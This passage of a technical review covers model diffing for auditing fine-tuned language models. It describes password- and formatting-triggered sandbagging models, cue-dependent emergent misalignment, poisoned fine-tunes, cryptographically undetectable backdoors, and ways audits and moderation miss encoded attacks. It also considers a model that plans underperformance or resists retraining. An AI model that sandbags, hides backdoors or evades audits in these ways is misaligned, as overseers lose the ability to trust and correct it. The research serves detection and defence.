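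Style can also be filtered out of the activations. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) passes the activation difference through an SAE, sets the latents for formatting, punctuation and tone to zero, and measures the size of what remains. In a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, this score perfectly separated clean medical fine-tunes from those with 1 per cent harmful examples. Fine-tunes on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens did not have unusual scores. The models were small and the harmful data was all medical advice, so the method may work less well on larger models or other kinds of harmful data. Filtering out style could also hide a safety change, since a model that stops adding warnings to medical advice has changed in both style and safety.

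### Choosing the reference

Auditors filter out harmless changes mainly through their choice of reference model. A comparison with the base model shows everything that fine-tuning changed. A comparison with a control fine-tune on the same subject and format removes most of the changes that the subject and format caused. A set of clean fine-tunes of the same base shows how much each measurement normally changes.

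Suppose an auditor examines a medical fine-tune and measures two latents, with these invented results:

| Measurement | "Advice without caveats" | "Concealing harm" |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation in the base model | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Mean activation in the suspect | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Rise in the suspect | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Rise in the control fine-tune | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Mean rise in 20 clean fine-tunes | 0.50 | 0.00 |
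| Standard deviation of that rise | 0.12 | 0.01 |

The latent for advice without caveats is four times as active in the suspect as in the base model, but this is less alarming than it looks because fine-tunes of this base model tend to give blunter answers. The latent rose almost as much in the control, and the suspect's rise is only (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.12 = 0.8 standard deviations above the clean average. The other latent rose by a tenth as much, but this is six standard deviations above its clean average, so the auditor should investigate it first. A high score is still not proof, because among 10,000 latents whose normal variation follows a bell curve, about 13 would exceed three standard deviations by chance.

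Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, apply the same idea to behaviour. They measured each of 16 failings, such as deception, with 200 multiple-choice questions, and found that a shift of only half a percentage point could be statistically significant. They therefore count a failing as having emerged only if the shift is significant and also exceeds

threshold = μ + K · σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the shift across six harmless fine-tunes of the same model, in subjects such as law and astronomy. They choose K separately for each model, so that harmless fine-tunes left out of the calculation exceed the threshold at most 5 per cent of the time. They estimate the resulting false alarm rate at 0.76 per cent. Six extra fine-tunes per base model is a reasonable cost for a service that offers a few base models, but a lot for someone checking a single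 download.

Subtracting a reference can also hide a danger. This mattered little in Emerge, where the controls showed almost no misalignment. But Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on even 100 harmless examples can destroy a model's refusals. If a control has lost its refusals too, the comparison will show no difference between two unsafe models. Public fine-tunes are a risky standard of normality for a similar reason. Yoshida and colleagues found that in many categories of harmful request the average public fine-tune was riskier than its base model, and that the standard deviation was larger than the average shift. An auditor who took such models as the normal range would accept some loss of safety as ordinary and flag only extreme cases. Auditors therefore still need the base model to judge how much harm a fine-tune does, even when another reference better shows what is unusual about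 it.

Even a good control is not enough to tell harmless changes from dangerous ones. In Nghiem and colleagues' matched runs, training on harmless answers to the same prompts still caused substantial drift. In Vetter and colleagues' same-domain comparison, the top-ranked latents were still mostly irrelevant. Petrowitsch and colleagues' harmless controls had also learned the trigger words.

### Five measures of a useful difference

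Kempf and colleagues compared two ways of finding differences between models' answers. The simpler method uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to describe how each pair of answers differs, clusters similar descriptions, and then uses Gemini to summarise each cluster as a hypothesis, such as "the fine-tune gives shorter answers". The other method runs both sets of answers through a separate Llama model and uses an SAE trained on Llama's activations to find latents that are active more often on one set. Neither method needs access to the internals of the models being compared, so both work on models that are available only as an online service.

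A language model then judges each hypothesis on new pairs of answers, without knowing which model it is supposed to describe. Let n be the number of pairs, n₊ the number in which the behaviour is stronger in the predicted model, and n₋ the number in which it is stronger in the other. Two of the five measures are

frequency = (n₊ + n₋) / n

accuracy = n₊ / (n₊ + n₋)

Earlier work used a single score equivalent to (n₊ − n₋) / n, which combines how often a behaviour appears with how consistently it appears in the predicted model. A behaviour that appears in 10 per cent of pairs, always in the predicted model, scores 0.1. A behaviour that appears in every pair, but in the predicted model only 55 per cent of the time, gets the same score even though its direction is close to chance. An auditor looking for rare harm needs to tell these cases apart.

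Three language models also rate each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for how interesting and how abstract it is. The fifth measure, the acceptance rate, is the share of hypotheses that the judge confirms on the answers they came from.

Across two fine-tunes and a pair of Gemini versions, the two methods performed about equally on accuracy, frequency and interestingness. The language-model method usually had a higher acceptance rate and produced more abstract descriptions of behaviour. For example, it found that the newer Gemini version used more tables, whereas the SAE method found more pipe and hyphen characters. A direct count confirmed that the newer version used tables in 13.9 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.7 per cent for the older one.

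None of the five metrics measures danger. Interestingness comes closest, since the raters' instructions mention safety, but it is a poor substitute because the wording of a hypothesis seems to have affected its score more than the seriousness of the behaviour. The raters gave 2.67 to the hypothesis that the misaligned Qwen model gave unethical, dangerous or harmful advice, and 3.33 to the hypothesis that it made things up. An SAE hypothesis about potentially harmful advice presented as a simple, confident solution scored 4.33.

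### Agents that assume the models are identical

Google DeepMind uses an agent that writes its own prompts to search for differences between models. Each run starts from one of 50 seed prompts and lasts up to 10 turns, and the agent can request up to five answers at a time from each model. It is instructed to assume that the models are identical, look for evidence strong enough to reject this at the 5 per cent significance level, and otherwise report no difference. In AuditBench, by contrast, Sheshadri and colleagues tell the investigator in one of their prompts that a planted behaviour exists, so the investigator has no reason to report finding nothing.

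The simplest test of a model-diffing agent is to give it the same model twice. Google DeepMind reports a low false alarm rate in this test. Chance alone would produce two or three false alarms in 50 runs with one proper test each at the 5 per cent level. An agent that tests a pattern on the same answers that suggested it will produce more. Google DeepMind expects separate agents for proposing and checking hypotheses would help. The test shows whether the agent reports differences that don't exist, but not whether it can tell a harmless difference from a dangerous one.

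To test whether the agent finds real differences, the researchers gave one copy of a model a hidden instruction, such as to reply in French when the prompt has fewer than 30 words. An instruction can affect answers even when its condition isn't met, so a second model checked each prompt and inserted the instruction only when it applied. On all other prompts the two copies were identical, and the researchers knew what the agent should find. The agent often solved these problems fully or in part, but was better at identifying the behaviour than the condition that triggered it.

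The researchers also compared the diffing agent with a nearly identical agent that could question only one model. They used subtler changes for this test because the single-model agent could often spot the obvious ones. The diffing agent almost always scored higher. In one case, the altered model used the opposite of its normal indentation in Python code whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. The diffing agent noticed the indentation, though not the role of animals. The single-model agent reported that the model named all the dogs and cats in its stories Barnaby. That may well be true, but the unaltered model probably does it too, and an auditor can't tell without a reference model to compare against.

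On real models, the agent's findings were varied and mostly harmless. Google DeepMind published the three differences that another Gemini model chose as most interesting for each of three pairs of Gemini models. Only two of the nine clearly concerned safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when refusing requests about weapons or violence, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite sometimes complied with unsafe requests that its predecessor refused. The other seven included a tendency to name heroes "Elias Thorne" and an extra blank line at the end of answers.

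### The model that assumes its user is a woman

Google DeepMind's agent and both of Kempf and colleagues' methods missed the planted behaviour in the Gemma 2 model that assumes its user is female. They instead found other real differences. The model's answers were shorter and less structured, and in Kempf and colleagues' tests they also contained repetition and invented facts.

Kempf and colleagues investigated why. The fine-tune does show the behaviour when someone asks it what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of their 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing it. They sampled 200 answers to each of the 57 from both models. The judges found the assumption in less than 7 per cent of answers from either model, with no significant difference between the models. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave the same result. The judging was also unreliable, since one judge treated the phrase "especially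 for women" as an assumption about the user in one travel article and as neutral in another.

The answers in this study contained almost nothing to find, so a better method of reading them would not have helped, though better prompts might have.

That explanation is weaker for Google DeepMind's agent, which could have asked about wedding clothes. Google DeepMind blames the test model's side effects, which is plausible, but the procedure probably contributed. Each run ends once the agent validates one difference, so all 50 runs could end with a report on short answers or missing formatting. Telling the agent in later runs which differences are already known might force it to look further.

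A noisy test model may also be realistic, since a customer's fine-tune on short answers could have the same side effects. One side effect was that the fine-tune stopped identifying itself as an AI in safety-critical conversations, which could matter more to a user than a wrong guess about gender. A test that gives credit only for the planted behaviour would count this finding as a failure.

### Sorting changes into categories

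In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) tried to sort the changes in an ordinary fine-tune by type. The fine-tune's developers had trained the Gemma 2 9B chat model further with SimPO, a method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. On LMArena, a site where people vote on models' answers, this raised the model's rating by 20 points, or 15 after an adjustment for style. In mathematics, the adjustment turned a 10-point gain into a 12-point loss.

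A crosscoder trained on the SimPO model and the chat model it was fine-tuned from had no latents specific to either one. Researchers then compared each with the raw Gemma model both descend from, which gave 92 latents specific to the SimPO model and 113 specific to the chat model. Claude 3 Opus labelled these latents, and the researchers grouped the labels into 30 categories and seven broader classes. By their count, SimPO increased the share of latents related to safety by 32.8 per cent and reduced the share related to detecting hallucinations by 68.5 per cent.

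These percentages are based on very few latents. Safety latents account for 18 of 112 in the chat model and 19 of 89 in the SimPO model, so their number rose by one, and most of the apparent increase comes from the smaller total. For hallucination detection, the counts are four and one. The latents also come from separately trained crosscoders, and retraining could easily change the counts by this much. Boughorbel and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis cannot show that these differences caused any change in performance. The categories are a reasonable way to organise a long readout, but the number of latents in each does not measure how safe the model is.

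SimPO changed how people rated the model, yet the crosscoder that compared the two versions directly detected nothing specific to either. Kassem and colleagues found that crosscoders of this type tend to miss narrow changes, so an empty result is weak evidence that two models behave alike.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* avoids the problem of separate dictionaries by using the same ready-made SAEs on the model before and after fine-tuning. GPT-5.4-mini sorted the affected latents into seven groups, including conversational style, document structure, code, safety and "collateral", which holds latents unrelated to the task. These unrelated latents changed consistently across different kinds of fine-tuning, so an odd latent in a readout does not by itself suggest that someone trained the model for a hidden purpose.

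### Turning a suspicious difference into a finding

Automatic labels work best as a first pass. Jiralerspong and Bricken had a language model flag any crosscoder latent that might relate to harm, accepting many false alarms to avoid missing something. They used the flags to choose which of thousands of latents to examine by hand and test by steering.

An auditor should first check that a reported difference in behaviour appears again in new answers. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI-driven searches report patterns that do not replicate. The tasks were mostly harmless, such as finding dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. Without statistical tests, 40 to 95 per cent of the reported patterns were false. This false discovery rate is a different measure from the share of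 harmless models that an audit flags.

Their basic remedy is to spend half the queries on finding hypotheses and the other half on testing them with fresh answers. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the pattern does not exist. They convert it to a score,

E = κ · p^(κ−1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 fixed in advance. With K hypotheses ranked from the highest score to the lowest, they accept the top k, where k is the largest number that satisfies

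k · E_k ≥ K / α

Here E_k is the kth highest score and α is the tolerated false discovery rate. Suppose there are ten hypotheses, κ is 0.5 and α is 0.1, so the right-hand side is 100. A p-value of 0.0001 gives a score of 50. One such result would fail alone, but two would pass together, since 2 × 50 = 100. A third hypothesis with a p-value of 0.01 would score only 5 and fail, although many researchers would call it significant.

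This procedure lowered the false discovery rate to about the chosen level but found 36 per cent fewer true patterns with the same number of queries. The team's improved method, DISCO, recovers some of this loss by adjusting the standard to the number of hypotheses actually tested. Small samples remain a problem. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) tested a similar check on held-out data and found that it reduced false reports but rarely confirmed real differences of 5 to 15 percentage points, so a difference that fails to replicate in a small test may still exist.

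Once a difference has replicated, targeted prompts can show when it appears and how much harm it does. The auditor should send the same prompts to the reference models and ask for specifics instead of a general verdict. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026), an AI auditor reported a hidden policy in all ten runs on a backdoored model, but also in nine of ten runs on a clean one. The two models could be told apart only when the auditor had to name the trigger.

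If the suspicion started from a latent, the remaining test is to steer the latent to see whether it causes the harmful behaviour. Suppressing it in the fine-tuned model tests this more directly than strengthening it in the base model, which may require a strength that the fine-tuned model never reaches. A drop in the behaviour is evidence that the latent contributes only if suppressing a random direction of the same size has less effect. If the harmful behaviour replicates but suppressing the latent does not reduce it, the auditor should still report the behaviour and look for another cause.

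## What diffing misses

Model diffing can miss changes that appear only on prompts nobody thought to include. It also misses faults that the base model already had, because both models share them. Published success rates may be too optimistic, since most come from test models whose faults could be unusually easy to detect.

### Misalignment that needs a cue

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) found that common remedies for emergent misalignment can remove it from a model's answers to ordinary questions but leave it in place when prompts resemble the bad training data.

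In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. Between 10 and 30 per cent of the recipes were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The fine-tuned models never gave misaligned answers to the ordinary versions of the test questions. With 20 per cent poisonous recipes, however, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 4.3 per cent of the time when asked how to make quick money in the maritime industry, and 8.7 per cent of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, matched the original model's, so that test would not have revealed the misalignment either.

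Another experiment used a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. The cue was a system prompt with instructions to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string.

| Fine-tune | Misaligned without cue (%) | Misaligned with cue (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
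| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | below 2.1 | 43.3 |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good examples | near 0 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near 0 | 7.1 |

The model that received 10,000 good examples after the insecure code was still about ten times as likely to give a misaligned answer with the cue as without it. Its misaligned answers were rare, and most came from two of the eight questions, but the original GPT-4o gave none. OpenAI's researchers almost eliminated emergent misalignment with brief retraining, but they measured it mainly on general questions, which may not have contained such a cue.

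The last row of the table, where the cue was a prompt about preparing class materials, matters for choosing a reference model. Betley and colleagues used models trained on code for teaching as controls because they seemed to stay aligned. When the cue is present, the GPT-4o version still mostly stays aligned (0.3 per cent), but the GPT-4.1 version does not. An auditor who used such a model as the control fine-tune could subtract part of the fault along with the harmless changes.

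Cues can also be hard to guess. In inoculation prompting, developers add a system prompt during training that requests or excuses a bad behaviour, so that the model does not show the behaviour when the prompt is absent. Anthropic uses the technique in training Claude. Dubiński and colleagues tried it on the dataset of harmless details that match Hitler's biography, with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They asked the models for their names, using the answer format of the training data. Without a system prompt, most of the inoculated models rarely or never answered "Hitler", whereas models trained without inoculation did so 31 per cent of the time. With the training prompt, the inoculated models answered "Hitler" almost every time. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

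Training a model on its own answers, or including written reasoning in the training data, reduced these effects but did not eliminate them. When GPT-4.1 had been trained to give false answers to trivia questions, it gave misaligned answers under the training prompt 11.6 per cent of the time if it had learned from its own answers, and 21.6 per cent if it had learned from another model's.

Dubiński and colleagues tested only behaviour, so applying their findings to model diffing requires inference. If a model shifts towards a harmful persona only after a cue, the mean activation difference on prompts without the cue may not show it. Trait monitors and latent rankings would have the same weakness when they use a fixed set of general prompts. The activations might still give some warning, as OpenAI's toxic persona latent did when it rose before the answers changed. Kempf and colleagues also suggest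 that access to the internals might have revealed their model's assumption about the user's gender, which hardly ever surfaced in its answers.

A weight difference does not depend on prompts, so it must contain whatever produces the conditional behaviour. But when 80 per cent of the training data is harmless, most of the weight change probably comes from that data, and the auditor would still have to recognise the rest.

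Activations may also help in choosing prompts. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that most strongly bring back a suppressed behaviour are closer in activation space to the context used for inoculation. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than measures based on the text alone. A developer who knows the inoculation prompt could use this to find risky prompts before release, but someone who has only downloaded the model would not have the inoculation prompt to compare against.

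### Deliberate underperformance

Developers and governments use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. A model that sandbags, meaning that it deliberately does badly on these tests, could therefore reach the public with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest run by the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners to find out whether auditors could detect sandbagging.

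A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify those two, then another 80 in a second phase, when they could also train the models. The table gives the blue team's confidence that each model was underperforming on at least one test.

| Model | What the red team had done | Phase 1 (%) | Phase 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
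| Cedar | Underperforms on many tests | 25 | 96 |
| Oak | Underperforms on hacking challenges | 93 | 49 |
| Baobab | Harmless, overuses double negatives | 92 | 92 |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switches language | 91 | 49 |
| Yew | Harmless, a small model padded with layers that do nothing | 95 | 95 |

Cedar and Oak were fine-tunes of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned to imitate the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Cedar recovered its full ability when a password of otherwise unused tokens came before the system prompt. Oak imitated the smaller model when the description of its tools used the usual four-space indentation, and recovered its ability when the indentation was two spaces.

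In the first phase, the blue team classified only Oak correctly and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. It relied mainly on reading transcripts and on checking whether different prompts improved the scores. Cedar's transcripts did not expose it because it made the same sort of mistakes as a genuinely weaker model. Probes, which are simple classifiers on activations, indicated deception in Cedar, but the team did not trust them because double negatives had triggered the same kind of probe in Baobab and Oak.

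In the second phase, the team trained models on a single correct solution to a test task. Cedar's scores rose sharply, which revealed that it had been underperforming, and the team also cleared Maple. They ran out of time to try this on the hacking challenges, where Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points in a later check. Harmless models sometimes improved too. Baobab, for example, gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. Training on a correct solution is therefore more reliable for removing underperformance than for identifying which models were underperforming.

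The contest did not test model diffing, because the rules barred the blue team from working out which models the suspects came from. Comparing the suspects' test scores with those of their originals might have been enough. The harmless models had to stay within five points of their originals on the tests used, while Cedar performed like a much smaller model. Yew was a padded copy of the model the blue team had as a trusted reference, so comparing the weights should have cleared it.

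A newly trained frontier model has no original version to compare it with, so there is no baseline for how well it should perform. Even with a baseline, a lower score does not prove sandbagging. Fine-tuning had made Baobab and Maple about ten points worse at the hacking challenges, and the red team then left those challenges out for both models.

After the contest, Taylor and colleagues used an existing SAE to compare the two underperforming models with the original Llama. A latent for admitting that information may be incorrect increased more from ordinary chat to the capability tests in Cedar than in the original. But it was not among Cedar's most active latents, and it correlated only weakly with the amount of underperformance. The original Llama's most active latent during the tests was for refusing an unethical request. An auditor without a reference model might have taken this for a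 sign of sandbagging. Perplexity differencing also failed to reveal underperformance in the institute's models.

These results may not carry over to a model that develops underperformance on its own. The red team trained its models directly to underperform, so the models did not have to reason about when to do so. A model that did reason about this might include its plan in its written reasoning, or it might resist the retraining that exposed Cedar.

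### Faults shared with the reference

Diffing removes whatever two models share, including their faults. If a base model flatters users in 30 per cent of its answers and the fine-tuned model does the same, a diff shows no change in flattery. Nghiem and colleagues' trait monitor failed for this reason on models that were misaligned from the start.

Using an unrelated model as the reference can help, because it is unlikely to contain the same planted backdoor. The auditor may also have no close predecessor to compare against, since new models often have new architectures, which is partly why Jiralerspong and Bricken developed their method. But an unrelated model may well share faults that both models learned from similar web text, and it will also differ from the suspect in many harmless ways.

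Behaviours may also be harder to detect the earlier they enter training. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) expect this because the traces of earlier behaviours become more diffuse and entangled with everything else the model learns, but they did not test it. If they are right, an auditor looking for faults from pretraining has to test the base model's behaviour directly as well as choose another reference.

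### What the impossibility proofs cover

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can give a classifier a backdoor that no efficient method can detect. One proof applies to any model but assumes that the auditor sees only inputs and outputs. The backdoored model behaves normally unless the input carries a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The auditor would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor, so comparing the model's outputs with the original's has practically no chance of exposing it. An auditor who can read the weights might still notice the added signature check.

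The other proof covers an auditor who has the architecture, the weights and the training data. It applies to a narrower class of algorithms, which learn from randomly generated features. The attacker uses the prescribed algorithm and data and tampers only with the random numbers.

Neither construction resembles the usual way to backdoor a language model, which is to fine-tune it on examples. In fine-tuning, the training process determines which weights change, and it tends to change more than the backdoor needs. In Khilar's models, for example, the backdoor did not depend on the weights that revealed its trigger. An attacker who designed the weight changes directly could avoid these unnecessary traces. The evidence that ordinary fine-tunes are easier to detect is only empirical, however, and some attackers will train specifically to avoid detection.

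### Are the test models too easy?

Most of the evidence for diffing comes from model organisms, which may have unrealistically strong traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* raises this concern about its own results.

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters. They trained 61 models, each with about a billion parameters, to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk would show it about equally often, which earlier comparisons had generally not done. An activation oracle then described each model's activation differences on unrelated prompts, and a language model tried to name the quirk from the descriptions.

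This succeeded 41.1 per cent of the time on average, but only 10.8 per cent of the time on the most realistic models, whose quirk came from altered examples in the developer's own preference training data. The rate was 16.3 per cent for new models from another family that had learned the quirk from a quirky model's answers. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary model organisms are easy to interpret partly because their training data has an unnatural style, and the new models were not trained on that data.

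Adding unrelated data did not reliably make the quirks harder to find. In eight comparisons with equal amounts of quirk data and unrelated data, the oracle's success rate fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and stayed about the same in four. This conflicts with the earlier finding that dilution weakens the trace, perhaps partly because dilution also weakened the false beliefs in those experiments. The new models are small and their quirks harmless, so the exact rates are weak evidence about dangerous behaviour in large models.

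Training can also damage a model organism, a test model with a planted behaviour, in ways that affect an audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace argue in *How to Train Your Model Organism* (2026) that researchers should check whether the model keeps its general abilities and writes naturally, as well as whether it has the planted behaviour. They examined 80 public models trained to follow a hidden rule, for example about when to buy a car, and to answer only yes or no. Relative to the base model, these models scored 86 per cent for chat quality and 47 per cent for the naturalness of their reasoning. Retraining them with DPO restored much of what they had lost.

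Results were mixed on whether this damage made hidden behaviour easier to find. If it did, healthier models should have been harder to audit, but the retrained models that regained the most ability tended to become easier to read with the logit lens. In 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, general knowledge correlated at 0.76 with how well the logit lens revealed the quirk.

Wang, Bau and Wallace then had an AI agent audit 163 medical models with planted biases about gender, age or race. Models with the race bias tended to reveal more of it if they had kept more of their medical accuracy. Those with the gender bias tended to reveal less of it if they had kept more of their chat quality. When the agent had no internal tools, its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. These correlations do not establish that damage to the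 models caused the differences, but they are a reason to distrust an auditing score based on a single kind of test model.

The agent could not compare the medical models with their base model, but the researchers used ADL to check how readable the activation differences between them were. On a scale where 1 means that the decoded tokens reveal nothing about the planted behaviour, the medical models scored at least 0.989 under every training method that added no chat data. Models trained on false baking documents scored about 0.75 to 0.78. Narrow fine-tuning can therefore teach a model a harmful bias while leaving almost no sign of it in what ADL decodes. This may be because the medical models were trained only on the choice of answer, with no long documents on a single theme.

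They also weakened the fine-tunes by averaging them with the base model:

W_merged = (1 − q) · W_base + q · W_tuned

Multiplying the weight change ΔW by q = 0.8 makes it 20 per cent smaller but leaves its directions exactly the same. In one age-bias model, this left the bias about as strong as before and brought general abilities closer to the base model's. A detector that relies on the size of the change would have a weaker signal, while one that relies on direction, or on Hurtado's concentration measure E₁, would give the same result.

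Test models are not always easier to audit than real ones, and nearly every tool did poorly on AuditBench's hardest models. Many real fine-tunes are also narrow. A company that trains a model on a few thousand examples about one product is doing much what a researcher does to build a model organism, and the training may leave similar traces. ADL revealed some of the fine-tuning in vision models trained on specialised images, but almost nothing of ordinary chat training. Success on model organisms is therefore a better guide to how diffing will perform on small, single-subject fine-tunes than on a developer's full training on varied data.

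## Screening customers' fine-tunes on hosted services

On a hosted service, a customer uploads training data, the provider fine-tunes one of its models on that data, and the finished model runs on the provider's servers. The provider therefore has the data, the weights of both the base and fine-tuned models and, after release, the conversations. It can run every comparison available to an outsider and many others. For example, it can train a control fine-tune with exactly the customer's settings, or calibrate a monitor once and use it on thousands of jobs.

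Screening is difficult because customers train so many models. OpenAI has said that thousands of organisations trained hundreds of thousands of models through its service. Presumably nearly all of these models were harmless, and their owners expected both privacy and a working product.

OpenAI is ending its fine-tuning service. It closed the service to new organisations in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tunes will run until their base model retires, which for GPT-4.1 is 14 January 2027. But other companies continue to offer fine-tuning. Microsoft has extended GPT-4o fine-tuning for existing customers, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers fine-tuning of its own Nova models, Claude 3 Haiku and several Llama models.

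A full screening pipeline would start by moderating the data, then run a low-compute internal check on every job. An agent would audit the flagged jobs, people would review what the agent found suspicious, and monitoring would continue after release. Providers already moderate data and monitor use, but the internal check and the agent's audit are research proposals.

### Data moderation and answer tests

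Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two automatic checks, as they stood in 2025. Before training, Microsoft scans the data for violence, sexual content, hate or unfairness, and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds material above a set severity. After training, it simulates conversations with the fine-tune and blocks deployment if harmful answers are too common. Customers cannot change the thresholds. A customer who pauses a job gets a usable checkpoint, which Microsoft also evaluates for safety.

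According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 categories, including illicit advice, threats and instructions for self-harm. Each category has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks a model that fails too many examples in any category. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, the guide for its model-hosting service, lists the models customers can fine-tune but mentions no safety screening.

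None of these three documents mentions comparing the fine-tune's activations or weights with the base model's. Even the tests of finished models apply a fixed threshold to the fine-tune alone, so a fine-tune could become much less safe and still pass if the base model started well below the threshold. Providers may do more than they publish.

Moderation filters are cheap, and OpenAI's is free, but they are poor at finding disguised attacks. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, ran eight attack datasets through OpenAI's moderation model, which flagged nothing in most of them. It flagged the most examples in two datasets built partly from HelpSteer, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. In one of these, 1 per cent of the examples were harmful, but every example the model flagged was harmless, including a passage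 about the fear of death.

Egler and colleagues trained all their attack models through OpenAI's service, so its checks at the time did not stop them. Testing the finished models on standard harmful requests is not enough either, because some of the models misbehave only when a request has the form they were trained to recognise.

### A cheap comparison on every job

The provider could use Nghiem and colleagues' trait monitor as the internal check. It takes little compute to run on each job, but the provider first has to calibrate it on dangerous fine-tunes of the same base model.

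CANARY, the style-filtering method by Parekh, needs no dangerous examples. The provider runs 10 to 30 prompts from the fine-tune's subject area, which could come from the customer's data, through both models. One-time setup requires a sparse autoencoder for each base model and some clean fine-tunes to establish the normal range of scores. If harmless fine-tunes' scores follow a bell curve, fewer than 2.5 per cent should exceed a threshold set two standard deviations above the clean average.

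CANARY succeeded at 1 per cent harmful data on Parekh's smallest model, where amplified sampling showed no harm until the share reached 7.5 per cent. Detection was harder on other models. By Parekh's formula, the smallest detectable share is about 0.3 per cent for that smallest model but 4.5 per cent for SmolLM2-1.7B. The largest model tested has 2 billion parameters, far fewer than models on hosted services usually have.

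Even a very accurate check produces mostly false alarms when dangerous jobs are rare. Let π be the share of fine-tunes that are dangerous, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate. The share of flags that are correct is then

correct flags = π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f]

Suppose 100 of 100,000 fine-tunes are dangerous, and the provider's monitor has the same miss rate (1.8 per cent) and false alarm rate (2.0 per cent) as the trait monitor had in testing. It would catch about 98 of the dangerous fine-tunes, but would also flag 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 4.7 per cent of the about 2,096 flags would be correct.

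Reducing false alarms would help far more than reducing misses. Halving the miss rate would catch about one more dangerous fine-tune, while halving the false alarm rate would spare 999 customers from being wrongly flagged. The false alarm rate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.4 to 4.4 per cent. About 20 per cent of flags would be correct at the lower end of that interval, and about 2 per cent at the upper end.

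The test rates may not carry over to a real service. Nghiem and colleagues measured them on checkpoints rather than whole jobs. Every false alarm in the test came from a run that later became dangerous, so the false alarm rate could be lower for jobs that stay harmless. However, customers train on far more varied data than the test included.

### An agent that reads the data

Egler and colleagues gave an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 the training data and let it question both the base model and the fine-tune. The agent could also run Python code and test either model on 330 harmful requests. In an adapted version of this test, it could rewrite the requests to match patterns in the training data. Another tool used a smaller model to summarise the entire dataset. The agent ended each audit with a risk score from 0 to 10. Unlike the investigator in AuditBench, it had to consider that nothing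 might be wrong.

The eight attacks covered disguised or encoded harmful training data, obedience under particular instructions, a backdoor, emergent misalignment from insecure code, and number sequences from a misaligned teacher model. The five benign fine-tunes used general instructions (Alpaca), HelpSteer, questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code requested for teaching. The agent audited each of the 13 models 20 times with each set of tools.

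The table shows the share of attack-model audits that the agent flagged when the threshold allowed false alarms in 1 per cent of benign-model audits.

| Tools | Detected (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| Standard test | 19.4 | 0.76 |
| Training data | 23.1 | 0.85 |
| Data and questions | 20.3 | 0.79 |
| Data, questions and standard test | 35.6 | 0.85 |
| Data, questions and adapted test | 47.7 | 0.87 |
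| Data, questions, adapted test and summaries | 4.2 | 0.81 |
| All of these and Python | 56.2 | 0.81 |

The training data was the most useful single source because the agent could use it to work out a trigger or an encoding and then confirm the attack. Without the data, the agent could compare the two models but had no guide to what to ask them, and it did little better than chance. In one audit, the base model failed to make sense of an encoded request, while the fine-tune gave a harmful answer in the same code. The agent's question tool always returned answers from both models, so the study does not show how much access to the base model helped.

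The detection rates are less precise than they look because each set of tools had only 100 audits of benign models. A false alarm rate of 1 per cent therefore means one false alarm, and a few high scores can change the threshold. That probably explains much of the jump from 4.2 to 56.2 per cent when Python was added, since the AUC did not change. With no false alarms allowed, the full set of tools detected only 6.2 per cent, compared with 45.3 per cent for data, questions and the adapted test. The 100 audits also covered only five models, a small sample of customers' fine-tuning.

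Some of the false alarms had a basis. The Kashmiri fine-tune occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were of little use. The agent also gave high scores to the protein fine-tune because it mistook the training data for false medical information. A provider would want to know about the Kashmiri model's failures to refuse but would have no reason to block the protein model.

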